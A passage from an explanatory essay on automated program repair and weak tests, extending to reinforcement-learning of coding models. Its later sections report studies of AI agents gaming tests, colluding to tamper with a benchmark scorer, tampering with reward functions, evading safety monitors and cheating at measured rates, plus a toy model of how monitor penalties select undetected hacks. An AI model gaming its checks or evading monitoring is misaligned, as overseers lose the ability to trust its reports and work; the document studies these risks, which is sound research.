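where *r* is the position of *ℓ* in the fault localization list, *β* sets how quickly the score falls down that list, *φ* is the list of features, written as ones and zeros, and *θ* is the list of learned weights. Training chooses the weights that make the human patches as probable as possible. Each feature that a candidate has multiplies its score by the exponential of that feature's weight. A negative weight moves such candidates down the list, and a ban would correspond to a weight of minus infinity.

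One defect in PHP allows a direct comparison between ranking and a ban. PHP programs can call `isset(str[1000])` to find out whether a string has a character at position 1000. This should never produce an error message, but in the faulty version it did. In simplified form, the code is:

```
if (position is outside the string) {
    report_error("Uninitialized string offset");
    result = "";
}
```

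The variable `type` is 3 when the request comes from `isset`. The correct patch puts `if (type != 3)` in front of the error report. SPR's patch instead inserts `if (type != 0) return;` at the same place. This suppresses the message but also makes the function return before it sets the result, which the failing test does not check.

Rule 6 of the seven forbids the early `return`, so SPR with the rules finds the correct patch, the only success it gained from them. Prophet keeps early returns in its search space but learned a large penalty for inserting a `return` before an assignment, so it tries the correct patch first. But when Long and Rinard allowed richer conditions in the baseline space, the number of plausible patches that Prophet found for this defect rose from 5 to 36, and the correct one fell to second, behind a wrong one.

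The baseline search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects. Prophet ranked a correct patch first for 15 of them, compared with 11 for SPR's hand-written order. Without the features that describe how the program uses its variables, Prophet did so for only 10. Several patches often make the same kind of edit to different variables, and these features help pick the right variable.

Results from the Java tool ACS offer some further support. ACS also repairs programs by inserting or changing conditions, and it ranks the possible conditions by finer criteria than earlier tools did. In the collection where 3 of the 43 patches from the Java version of Kali are correct, 32 of the 45 patches from ACS are correct. However, the collection combines patches from many studies, so the two tools were not tested on the same task in the same setting.

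Unlike a ban, a ranking cannot make a tool return nothing. SPR returned a plausible patch for 38 of the 69 defects, but its space contained a correct patch for only 19. So for at least 19 defects, a better ranking could only have replaced one wrong patch with another. A ban can do better in such cases. The correct fix for one libtiff defect changes several statements and lies outside SPR's space. SPR returned a patch whose condition disables a branch, while SPR with the seven rules returned nothing.

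### PHP's large test suite

PHP has 8,471 tests, and the other seven programs in the benchmark have between 12 and 773. Comparing PHP with the others gives a first indication of how the strength of the tests affects a search in the same kind of space.

Prophet found 285 plausible patches for the PHP defects in the baseline space, and 18 of them (about one in 16) were correct. For the other programs, it found 2,564 plausible patches, and 7 of them (about one in 366) were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's larger test suite.

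Ranking also made less difference for PHP, because the tests had already removed most wrong patches. Long and Rinard imagined a developer who reads up to ten plausible patches per defect and stops at the first correct one. This developer would get a correct patch for an average of 10.4 PHP defects by reading Prophet's patches in a random order, and for 11 by reading them in Prophet's order. For the other programs, Prophet's order raises the number from 2.1 to 5.

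The larger suite is probably part of the explanation, but the researchers compared different programs with different defects instead of changing only the tests. PHP's baseline search spaces were also about 40% smaller on average.

The longer version of the study lists results for each defect, and these vary widely under the same suite. Prophet found exactly one plausible patch for each of five PHP defects, but 69, 72 and 92 for three others. It found 14 for a defect in gzip, which has only 12 tests. The result for a given defect depends mainly on whether some test exercises the code around it, and the total number of tests is only a rough guide to this. A controlled test would repeat the PHP searches with random subsets of PHP's suite, much as Smith and colleagues did with homework programs.

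PHP's large test suite also did not prevent Prophet from doing worse in a wider search space. The extensions added no correct patches for PHP defects beyond the 13 that already had one in the space, and the number of defects for which Prophet's first patch was correct fell from 10 to 4. Prophet found a wrong patch first for four defects and no patch in time for five. The suite has thousands of tests and takes a long time to run, which may be why PHP accounts for most of the searches that ran out of time.

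### How restrictions fail

Sometimes the restriction excludes the correct patch. The correct fix for one PHP defect deletes an if-statement, and both GenProg and Kali find it. Rule 2, which prevents many bad patches, forbids this deletion. With the rules, GenProg returned a wrong patch instead, losing one of its three successes. Limits on where a tool may edit can also exclude the correct patch. The correct patch for one defect in the web server lighttpd changes a statement at position 1,926 of the fault localization list, beyond the baseline limit of 200.

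In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the rules eliminated only this one of 15 correct patches. But all 15 came from the benchmark that the researchers had studied when they wrote the rules, and they had deliberately based the rules on features that the correct patches there lacked. The loss could be larger on unfamiliar defects. The CoREBench results don't show whether it is, because neither tool found a correct patch there.

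More often, the tool finds another wrong patch that the restriction allows. When GenProg could not delete code, it inserted early returns. SPR has no edit that simply deletes a statement, but it could disable code by adding a condition that is never true. The seven rules forbid both kinds of edit, but the 34 CoREBench defects for which SPR had produced wrong patches still had wrong patches with the rules in place.

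Adding `balance != 100` to the check in the withdrawal function breaks none of the seven rules. The patch deletes nothing, inserts no exit, and uses a condition that is true for some balances and false for others. Another rule could forbid comparing a parameter with a constant from the failing test, but it would also exclude `type != 3`, the correct fix for the PHP defect, which has the same form. A tool can distinguish the two patches only if it has information about what each program should do.

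## Strengthening the tests a repair tool must pass

A test supplies this kind of information for one input if the script running it compares the program's output with the right answer. Many scripts in GenProg's benchmark did not make this comparison.

### Scripts that accepted wrong outputs

GenProg's developers had published 414 patches for the benchmark. Qi and colleagues found that 304 of them, all for libtiff or PHP, produce a wrong output for at least one input in the test suite.

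For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts ran one of the library's tools and checked only that it exited with code 0. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 passed this check but produced wrong outputs. The scripts seem to have come from libtiff's own developers and may have been good enough for them, since a person who fixes a defect also tries to keep the output right.

The PHP error was less obvious. The PHP defects are in the interpreter, the program that runs PHP code, and the script that runs the interpreter's tests is itself written in PHP. GenProg's harness ran this script on the patched interpreter instead of a working one, so a patch could affect its own grading. If a patch made the interpreter quit early with exit code 0, the harness recorded a pass even if a test had failed. The harness also ignored the part of the result that would have revealed a crash, so a patch could pass by crashing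 the test script. Of 196 PHP patches, the harness accepted 167 that fail at least one test. In the slides for their talk on the paper, Qi and colleagues show one of these as `main(){ exit(0); }`, which exits immediately and reports success.

RSRepair's developers used the same harness, and only 5 of RSRepair's 75 libtiff patches give the right outputs. By the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the benchmark's maintainers had corrected the crash error, but the harness still ran PHP's tests on the patched interpreter, and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code. The benchmark's website, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, warns that some of the benchmark's test suites are too weak to support strong claims about correctness.

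### Rerunning GenProg with better tests

Qi and colleagues then corrected the harness. They changed 73 libtiff scripts to compare the output image, or data about it, with the correct image or data. They also added tests that expose the plausible but wrong patches GenProg had found. Then they reran GenProg for every combination of defect and random seed that had produced a wrong patch.

GenProg found 13 new patches, all of them wrong, for two defects, one in libtiff and one in lighttpd. The researchers wrote two more tests to expose these patches. When they ran GenProg again with the added tests, it found no patches.

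One possible explanation is that GenProg's search space contains no correct patches for these defects. Of the 20 defects for which SPR's search space was known to contain a correct patch, only 3 have one in GenProg's.

GenProg's search is also hardly better than a random one. GenProg favours candidates that pass more tests, but most of these defects have only one failing test. The unpatched program already passes all the others, so no partial repair can score between it and a finished repair. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly needs fewer attempts to find a patch.

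The rerun cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the limited search space probably matters more. GenProg had already correctly fixed two defects, and SPR's patches suggest that a better search would have correctly fixed about one more. AE found a correct patch for a PHP defect for which GenProg found no patch.

Qi and colleagues summarize the result as "Stronger Test Suites Don't Help". The stronger tests did not lead GenProg to any new correct patches, but they did stop it from returning wrong ones, which also helps a programmer. The result also doesn't apply to every tool. If a tool would try some wrong patches before a correct one, better tests can lead it to the correct patch by rejecting the wrong ones. This happened once with SPR in an experiment described below.

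The experiment also doesn't show that an ordinary improvement in the tests would stop GenProg's wrong patches. The researchers knew what the programs should do, and they wrote the new tests after studying the wrong patches. Even so, GenProg produced 13 more wrong patches that passed the improved suites.

### Expected outputs for generated tests

Writing tests by hand for each wrong patch takes a lot of work. EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, can produce thousands of tests by searching for inputs that together run as much of the code as possible. But it has no independent source for the right answers, so it uses the program's current behavior as the expected output. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that this assumes the code is correct.

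The assumption is reasonable if the program works and the tests only have to show whether a later change breaks it, but it fails if the program needs repair. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function `add(x, y)` that mistakenly subtracts when `x` is 10. A test generated for 5 and 5 expects 10, which is right. A test generated for 10 and 8 expects 2, the faulty output, so any correct patch will fail it. An earlier version of the study, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), notes that if one generated test records the fault, a tool whose patches must pass every test can only return a wrong patch.

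Yu and colleagues designed a method called UnsatGuided to discard such tests. It works with repair tools that turn the tests into a logical constraint and have a solver find code that satisfies it. The researchers used Nopol, a tool of this kind that repairs conditions in Java programs. The method has four steps:

1. Nopol looks for a patch using only the tests that people wrote. If it finds none, the process ends.
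2. EvoSuite generates tests for the files that this patch changes, recording the outputs of the faulty program.
3. UnsatGuided adds the generated tests one at a time. After each addition, it runs Nopol again with twice the time that the first patch took. If Nopol finds a patch, the new test stays. If not, UnsatGuided discards the test, because it probably contradicts the others.
4. After the last test, UnsatGuided returns the most recent patch.

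The following function behaves like an example in the paper. The condition should be `x > 0 && x < 8`, so the function gives wrong results for 5, 6 and 7.

```
int f(int x) {
    if (x > 0 && x < 5)
        return x + 1;
    return x - 1;
}
```

Suppose the human-written tests give the correct outputs −1, 2, 8 and 9 for the inputs 0, 1, 7 and 10. The repair tool might return `x > 0 && x < 10`, which is wrong for 8 and 9. EvoSuite then generates a test from the faulty program that requires `f(8)` to be 7. This test is correct and forces the tool to find the right condition. Another generated test wrongly requires `f(5)` to be 4. The function has to add 1 to both 1 and 7, and in this example the tool can only write conditions that cover an unbroken range, so it cannot also satisfy the new test. UnsatGuided therefore discards that test.

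Suppose the tests cover 0, 1, 6 and 8 instead. The tool might return `x > 0 && x < 7`, an incomplete fix that is still wrong for 7. A test generated from the faulty program asserts that `f(7)` is 6, and the incomplete fix gives this result. UnsatGuided therefore finds no contradiction and keeps the test, which makes the correct condition fail the suite.

### What UnsatGuided improved

Yu and colleagues tried the method on 224 defects in four Java projects, usually with 30 different random seeds for EvoSuite. Nopol on its own found patches for 42 of the defects.

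To grade the patches, the researchers ran the generated tests on the developers' fixed code. If a test failed, its expected output reflected the bug, so they replaced that output with the fixed program's. The resulting tests were correct both for inputs the program had always handled properly and for inputs affected by the bug.

Nopol's original patches caused detectable regressions for 19 defects. UnsatGuided reduced these regressions for 16 defects, eliminating them for six, and made regressions worse for two patches. The original patches were incomplete fixes for 13 defects. UnsatGuided improved two of these patches, worsened two and made no difference to the other nine.

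In one success, which resembles the withdrawal function, a condition in a mathematics library used `>=` where it should have used `>`. Nopol's first patch added a second condition that contradicted the first, so the code they controlled could never run. With the generated tests, 21 of the 30 runs instead added a condition that the value is not zero, which has the same effect as changing `>=` to `>`. The two patches that were already correct stayed correct, so the number of defects with a correct patch rose from two to three. Another 14 of the original patches were wrong but passed all the generated tests, even with corrected expected outputs, because EvoSuite had not found inputs that exposed the errors.

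UnsatGuided removed misleading tests mainly where they did little harm. For 17 of the 42 defects, EvoSuite had recorded faulty behaviour in at least one test. UnsatGuided discarded all of these tests for four defects, where the human tests had already led Nopol to a patch that handled the faulty inputs correctly. It kept some or all of them for the other 13, the same 13 defects for which Nopol's first patch was an incomplete fix. Because an incomplete fix leaves part of the fault in place, it can still pass tests that record the faulty behaviour of that part.

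Yu and colleagues argue that any method that generates its tests from the faulty program has the same limitation. The new tests add correct information about what a patch must preserve where the program is right, but they add only incorrect information where it is wrong.

For tools that can list several plausible patches, the 2017 version also describes MinImpact, which returns the patch that fails the fewest generated tests. A correct patch can still be returned if it fails the tests that record the fault, but a patch that repairs less of the fault may fail fewer of them and be returned instead. Both methods often changed which patch a tool returned, but they had little effect on whether it was correct.

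Language models can derive the expected output from sources other than the code. *AugmenTest* (2025) has them use the documentation and developers' comments. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for 10 real Java defects, and these agreed more closely with the written requirement than with the program under test. However, the researchers wrote each requirement after comparing the faulty code with the fix, and a programmer with an unsolved defect has no fix to compare. Tests that language models generate from faulty code can also repeat its faults. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, an earlier study found that this lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%.

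### Crashes and memory errors

Another approach is to look only for behaviour that is wrong in any program. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) describes Opad, which does this for C programs. A fuzzer randomly changes the inputs of existing tests and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. Opad then checks for crashes and memory errors, such as reading a value that the program never set or failing to release memory it no longer needs.

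A large program usually has defects besides the one under repair, so a correctly patched program may still crash on some of the new inputs. Opad therefore rejects a patch only if the patched program crashes on an input that the faulty one handles, or has additional memory errors or leaks. Yang and colleagues found that if Opad also counted failures that the two versions share, it would reject correct patches for 53% of the defects.

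Opad's overall result, 321 of 427 wrong patches rejected, depends heavily on one libtiff defect, which accounts for 248 of the 321. For all the other defects, Opad rejected 73 of 179 wrong patches, or 41%. It also rejected the correct patch for that libtiff defect, because the patch lets the program continue to an outdated check that halts it. The faulty version stops before reaching that check. Some or all of the 248 wrong patches may have failed for the same reason as the correct one, so they are poor evidence that Opad can distinguish wrong patches from correct ones.

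Yang and colleagues also combined Opad with SPR, so that SPR kept searching whenever Opad rejected a patch. SPR returned correct patches for 11 defects on its own and for 12 with the crash check. With all the checks, the total fell to 10, because the memory checks on the new inputs rejected correct patches for two PHP defects.

The additional success was on a libtiff defect that required changing a condition from `> 1` to `> 2`. The condition controls code that estimates missing sizes in damaged image files. SPR's first 13 patches disabled this code but still passed the existing tests. When the fuzzer supplied damaged images, the patched programs used a meaningless number as a list index and crashed. Opad rejected all 13, and SPR went on to find the correct patch. Finding it initially took over 100 minutes, but less than 10 once Opad started with the tests that had rejected earlier patches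 and stopped at the first failure.

Memory checks can expose wrong patches without any new tests. On the developers' own inputs, they caught 42 wrong patches whose outputs had passed the existing scripts.

Opad cannot detect a wrong answer that causes neither a crash nor a memory error. For example, if we delete the check from the withdrawal function, `withdraw(100, 500)` returns −400 without crashing. Fix2Fit, which uses a crash check during the search itself, has the same limitation.

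Yang and colleagues examined how much a better oracle could help if the test inputs stayed the same. For 9 of their 45 defects, some inputs made the faulty program run differently from the correct one in the relevant code. For one libtiff defect, 2,310 of the 5,967 inputs did so. Such inputs might expose more wrong patches if paired with the right expected outputs. They found no such inputs for the other 36 defects, so better oracles alone would not have been enough.

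### Asking a person what should stay the same

A programmer who can't give the right output for every input may still know which inputs the defect doesn't affect. *Poracle* (Ismayilzada et al., 2023) uses this knowledge to check patches for Java programs. The programmer takes the failing test, replaces its fixed values with variables, and adds a preservation condition, which states when the old and patched programs should give the same output. A fuzzer then tries many values, starting near those in the original test. If the condition holds but the outputs differ, Poracle rejects the patch.

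For the withdrawal function, the condition could be `amount != balance`. The programmer doesn't have to say what the function should return, since the faulty version already gives the right output whenever this condition holds. Deleting the check changes the result of `withdraw(100, 500)`, so Poracle would reject that patch. It would also reject the patch that adds `balance != 100`, which the seven anti-patterns allow. It would accept the correct patch, `amount > balance`, which changes the output only when the two numbers are equal. But it would also accept a patch that returns 0 only when both are 100, because this patch breaks nothing, even though it leaves most of the fault in place.

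Ismayilzada and colleagues wrote conditions for 77 defects and tested Poracle on 458 patches, 326 of them wrong and 132 correct. They compared it with the behaviour filter from Xiong and colleagues and with a Java imitation of Opad that rejects a patch if the patched program throws an exception (Java's way of signalling an error) that the faulty version doesn't. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from their reported percentages.

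| Filter | Wrong patches rejected (of 326) | Correct patches rejected (of 132) |
|---|---|---|
| Poracle | 197 | 2 |
| Poracle without the conditions | 196 | 63 |
| Behaviour filter | about 100 | about 9 |
| Imitation of Opad | about 52 | about 21 |

Without the conditions, Poracle rejects a patch for any change in output, including changes that repair the defect. It still rejected nearly as many wrong patches as it did with the conditions, but it rejected 73 of them only by coincidence, because the changed output that triggered the rejection was correct. The main benefit of the conditions was that they kept Poracle from rejecting 61 correct patches.

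The imitation of Opad rejected about 16% of the wrong patches and about 16% of the correct ones, so a remaining patch was no more likely to be correct than before. The cause is probably the use of Java rather than a weakness in the original Opad. Crashes in C are nearly always errors, but a correct Java patch may throw an exception on purpose. For example, one of the 77 defects is in a greatest common divisor function that returns a wrong number when the result is too large to represent, when it should throw an exception.

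Poracle also helped with longer lists of patches. JAID, a repair tool that lists every plausible patch it finds, produced patches for 28 of the 77 defects. Poracle cut the number of patches a programmer would have to read by an average of 108 per defect and kept all 14 correct ones. The behaviour filter removed more of the wrong patches but also removed 12 of the correct ones.

These results depend on good conditions, which the researchers wrote themselves. The conditions were mostly short, averaging fewer than two operators such as `>` or `&&`. For example, if the defect makes the program throw an unexpected exception, it may be enough to require that the patched program produce the same output as the old version whenever the old version finishes normally.

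The researchers also had 66 software engineering students write conditions for two defects each, after a 75-minute tutorial. Of the 132 conditions, 81 were correct. Another 22 covered too few inputs, so they could miss wrong patches but would not reject a correct one. The remaining 29 included inputs whose output should have changed, so they could reject a correct patch. The students picked the correct patch out of ten more often with Poracle than by reading the patches. However, this comparison favoured Poracle, because the researchers had chosen the nine wrong patches for each question from those it had already rejected in their own tests.

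Even a perfect preservation condition does not specify what the program should do on the inputs that the defect affects, so Poracle, like UnsatGuided, has difficulty with incomplete fixes. Formal contracts specify the right result for every input, so they could expose these fixes too, but Ismayilzada and colleagues point to evidence that developers often write them imprecisely, which causes many false alarms.

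## What changes when the optimizer is a model in training

GenProg starts every search with the same editing rules and does not learn from one defect to the next. If it passes the tests by deleting a security check, the bad patch affects only that program, and GenProg is no more likely to delete a check next time. But when a language model in training passes by deleting a check, training makes similar edits more likely in later attempts, including on other tasks.

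Prophet comes closer to a trained model, but it learned its ranking from human developers' patches before it repaired anything. Training on test results is more like a version of Prophet that learns from its own passing patches. In Long and Rinard's experiments, only 25 of the 2,849 plausible patches that Prophet found in its baseline search space were correct, so this version would have learned almost entirely from incorrect patches.

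Language models start from a much better position. Rajan examined 873 attempts from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tests with a patch that was not identical to the reference fix. A language model reviewed the patches that behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the task. Based on its verdicts, 6.9% of the 873 were wrong. Further reviews, also by models, gave estimates between 6.4% and 10.5%. In training, the initial share of wrong fixes is less of a concern than whether that share grows.

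### A search space without a list

A repair tool chooses from a fixed set of edits, and often none of them gives a correct patch. A language model can write any code, so a correct patch is almost always possible in principle. In practice, the patch also has to be probable enough for the model to write it, and a fix that would appear once in a million attempts is effectively unavailable.

Training changes how likely a model is to make each kind of edit, which makes it harder to list forbidden edits. Tan and colleagues could derive seven rules from the wrong patches of GenProg and SPR because both tools would keep making the same kinds of edits. A list based on a model's wrong patches may be out of date after further training.

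A model that works as an agent can also act on its surroundings. Some of GenProg's patches interfered with their own grading by accident, but an agent that can run commands can deliberately look for the scorer. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to exchange messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used the messages to work together on ways to fool or tamper with the benchmark's automated scorer.

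### Knowledge of code and of graders

GenProg had no information about what correct code looks like, apart from the program it was repairing, and the easiest way for it to pass the tests was usually to delete code. A language model has learned from a great deal of working code, so the correct fix is often among the first things it writes. Rajan found this even when asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the task. When the prompt did not show the reference fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed were the reference fix. Rajan's explanation is that when a fix is small, it is also the shortest patch that passes.

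But models also know about tests and graders. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier models' hacks were usually simple or took a long time to learn, while recent models often reason about how their evaluation works and then carry out a hack in several steps. The same tests therefore offer less protection against a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 4 could exploit the tests in 22.4% of Rajan's SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 could exploit them in 57.8%.

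Unlike GenProg, a model may acquire some of this knowledge from training documents about cheating. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack but contain no examples of it. This training increased or decreased how often the models hacked, depending on the documents.

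### How quickly a shortcut spreads

A small hypothetical example shows what it means for the searcher to change. Its numbers are made up and come from no study.

A model attempts a set of tasks either honestly or by taking a shortcut, such as deleting whatever code triggers a test failure. Honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time, and those that pass are correct. The shortcut passes 90% of the time but never solves the task. At first, the model takes the shortcut in 5% of its attempts.

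At these rates, about 14% of a repair tool's passing results would be shortcuts (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 of all attempts, out of 0.33 that pass). That share would stay the same however many defects the tool worked on.

Training changes the share of attempts that are shortcuts. The average reward here is 0.33, so under the scheme that Xu and colleagues use, a shortcut has an average advantage of 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57, and an honest attempt has an average advantage of 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03. Training reinforces each honest attempt that passes, but on average it slightly discourages honest work.

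The gap between the two advantages is 0.6, which is simply the difference between the pass rates. Suppose that each training step multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by the exponential of this difference. If *s* is the pass rate of the shortcut and *h* that of honest work, the ratio after *n* steps is

(1/19) × exp(*n* × (*s* − *h*)).

The shortcut is in the majority once this ratio exceeds 1, which takes ln 19 ÷ (*s* − *h*) steps, or about 2.94 ÷ (*s* − *h*). With the original tests, it takes 4.9 steps.

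| Change | Shortcut passes | Honest work passes | Share of shortcuts after 10 steps | Shortcut in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 96% | after about 5 steps |
| Better tests | 40% | 30% | 13% | after about 29 steps |
| Still better tests | 20% | 30% | 2% | never |
| Tests that also reject correct work | 20% | 10% | 13% | after about 29 steps |
| Shortcut made impossible | – | 30% | 0% | never |

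Without any change, the share of attempts that actually solve the task falls from 28.5% to 1.3% after ten steps. The results still look like progress because the share that pass the tests rises from 33% to 87%.

The steps are in arbitrary units, and the growth rule is a simplification. With the same step size, the most basic form of reinforcement learning would be about ten times slower at first, because the model rarely tries the shortcut early on and so gets little feedback on it. But the shortcut would still grow whenever *s* is greater than *h* and shrink whenever *s* is less than *h*.

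### What tests and restrictions achieve in the example

Better tests can let some shortcuts through, as long as shortcuts pass less often than genuine solutions. If a shortcut passes 20% of the time and genuine solutions pass 30%, the model eventually stops using the shortcut.

Conversely, a filter that would help a repair tool can fail in training. The tests in the fourth row of the table cut the shortcut's pass rate from 90% to 20% but also reject two thirds of the correct solutions. A repair tool would benefit from them, because they keep a third of the correct results and only two ninths of the wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that a passing result is correct by 1.5. A model in training would still learn the shortcut, because the shortcut passes 20% of the time and a genuine attempt passes only 10%. False rejection loses a repair tool some of its successes, but in training it can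 determine which behaviour the model learns.

Timing also matters. Suppose the developers introduce the 20% tests only after ten steps with the original ones, when there are 21 shortcuts for every honest attempt. With the new tests, that ratio falls by about a tenth per step, so it takes 60 steps to bring the shortcut back to 5% of attempts. In contrast, when a repair tool's developers improve its tests late, the next search gets the full benefit immediately.

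Even delaying a shortcut can be enough if honest work improves in the meantime. Suppose the pass rate of honest work rises by one percentage point with each step. A shortcut that passes 40% of the time then peaks at about 8% of attempts after ten steps and declines. A shortcut that passes 90% of the time nevertheless makes up most attempts by the sixth step.

Making the shortcut impossible eliminates it immediately, whatever the tests accept, but doesn't eliminate other shortcuts. If another one also passes 90% of the time and starts at just 0.1% of attempts, it will make up the majority after about 12 steps. That is only seven steps later than the first shortcut, which was fifty times as common at the start. In a repair tool, the rarer shortcut would stay at 0.3% of passing results.

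Very hard tasks are the worst case. If honest work never passes, *h* is zero and any shortcut that sometimes passes will eventually dominate. A shortcut that passes 10% of the time is in the majority after about 29 steps. The model learns nothing until an attempt passes, and the first to pass will be a shortcut. Stronger tests help only if they reject the shortcut every time. Developers could also leave out tasks that the model cannot yet solve honestly.

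Weak tests do not always do visible damage. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. Part of the reason may be that a model gains little from shortcuts when it can already solve most of the problems honestly. The experiment is weaker evidence about long tasks where honest attempts usually fail.

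### Penalties for cheating

Developers can also have a monitor, often another language model, read each attempt and subtract reward when it detects cheating. In the example, suppose the monitor catches 70% of shortcuts and subtracts one point each time. The shortcut's expected reward drops from 0.9 to 0.2, below that of honest work, and the model eventually stops using it.

But suppose that the model occasionally uses a variant that the monitor catches only 10% of the time. The variant's expected reward is 0.8. Even if it starts at just 0.1% of attempts, it takes over after about 14 steps. The penalty has replaced the original shortcut, which was usually detected, with one that the monitor usually misses.

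Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if breaking a safety rule earns more expected reward after penalties than keeping it, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what the developers want. More training can then make the model better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Baum thinks a better monitor helps but leaves this incentive in place. Separate training in good behaviour may not remove it either, since a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to respect the rules in only one of them.

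*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around the problem, called GRAFT. When the monitor detects a hack, GRAFT confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, instead of lowering the reward. The developers remove these parameters after training. In the paper's experiments, this could prevent even hacks that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. So far, the method has been tried only on small models with simple monitors.

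Program repair has no counterpart to this method. It restricts what the optimizer learns from its attempts, without restricting the outputs or the tests. It still depends on an oracle, because the monitor has to recognize some of the hacks.

### Habits that outlast the environment

In the example, the model learns a shortcut for one set of tasks. Discarding the faulty tasks may not remove the problem, because training reinforces whatever led to the reward, and this may be more general than one trick on one task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a coding model that deletes a check to pass a test might learn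 to delete checks, to look for weak tests, or to do whatever a grader rewards.

Several experiments suggest that models learn something broader than the original trick. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compares models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of exploits. Fine-tuning mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when a prompt told them to look, though two models could carry out one type of exploit only after fine-tuning. When the prompt did not ask for hacks, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, still exploited the tests in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

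*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless hacks also became willing to use hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers caution that the models may have recognized that they were being tested, which could have affected the result.

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a study of a model that had often hacked its rewards during reinforcement learning. The model was willing to tamper with its reward function, gave advice on how to build bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Its written reasoning in these cases showed a strong desire for a high score. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would have earned a high reward.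 The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or to sabotage research.

A developer who tests such a model only in ordinary conversation, where nothing is scored, could conclude that training had done no harm. The problem would appear only when the model had a task to pass and a way to cheat.

Hu, Ward and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), as evidence that reward hacking could generalize to research sabotage. Their own 2026 study looked for such sabotage and did not find it. How far reward hacking generalizes therefore seems to depend on the model and on how it learned to hack. Neither study suggests that hacking stays confined to the tasks where a model learned it.

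*Coding or Cheating?* tested models already in use and found that nearly all of them looked for leaked answers in an environment that contained none, mostly on the hardest tasks. The paper attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers. That would fit the example, in which shortcuts gain the most reward where honest work seldom passes, but the study trained no models, so it could not test the explanation. A model might also infer from its general knowledge of benchmarks that an answer could have leaked. The baseline model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not look for leaked answers, so being good at coding does not inevitably lead to the habit.

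Cheating can even spread between agents without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated too. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

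Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated themselves. A repair tool discards a patch that fails its tests, but an agent that reads about a rejected cheat has learned how to do it. A stronger oracle may therefore prevent less cheating than its rejection rate suggests if agents can still see the rejected work.

### How often current models cheat

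In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

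| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

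With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the highest and lowest results is far too large to be chance.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than passing tests with wrong code. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's cheating rates therefore don't measure how often a model special-cases its tests.

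Cheating rates vary widely even among models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. So training models on automatically scored tasks doesn't have to produce a high rate of cheating. The figures don't show whether sealed environments, better tests or some other change in training lowered the rates.

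Cheating also depends on the situation. In Vaid's first round, before agents had a teammate's cheat to copy, 33% of them cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

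## Restricting what a coding model can reach and change

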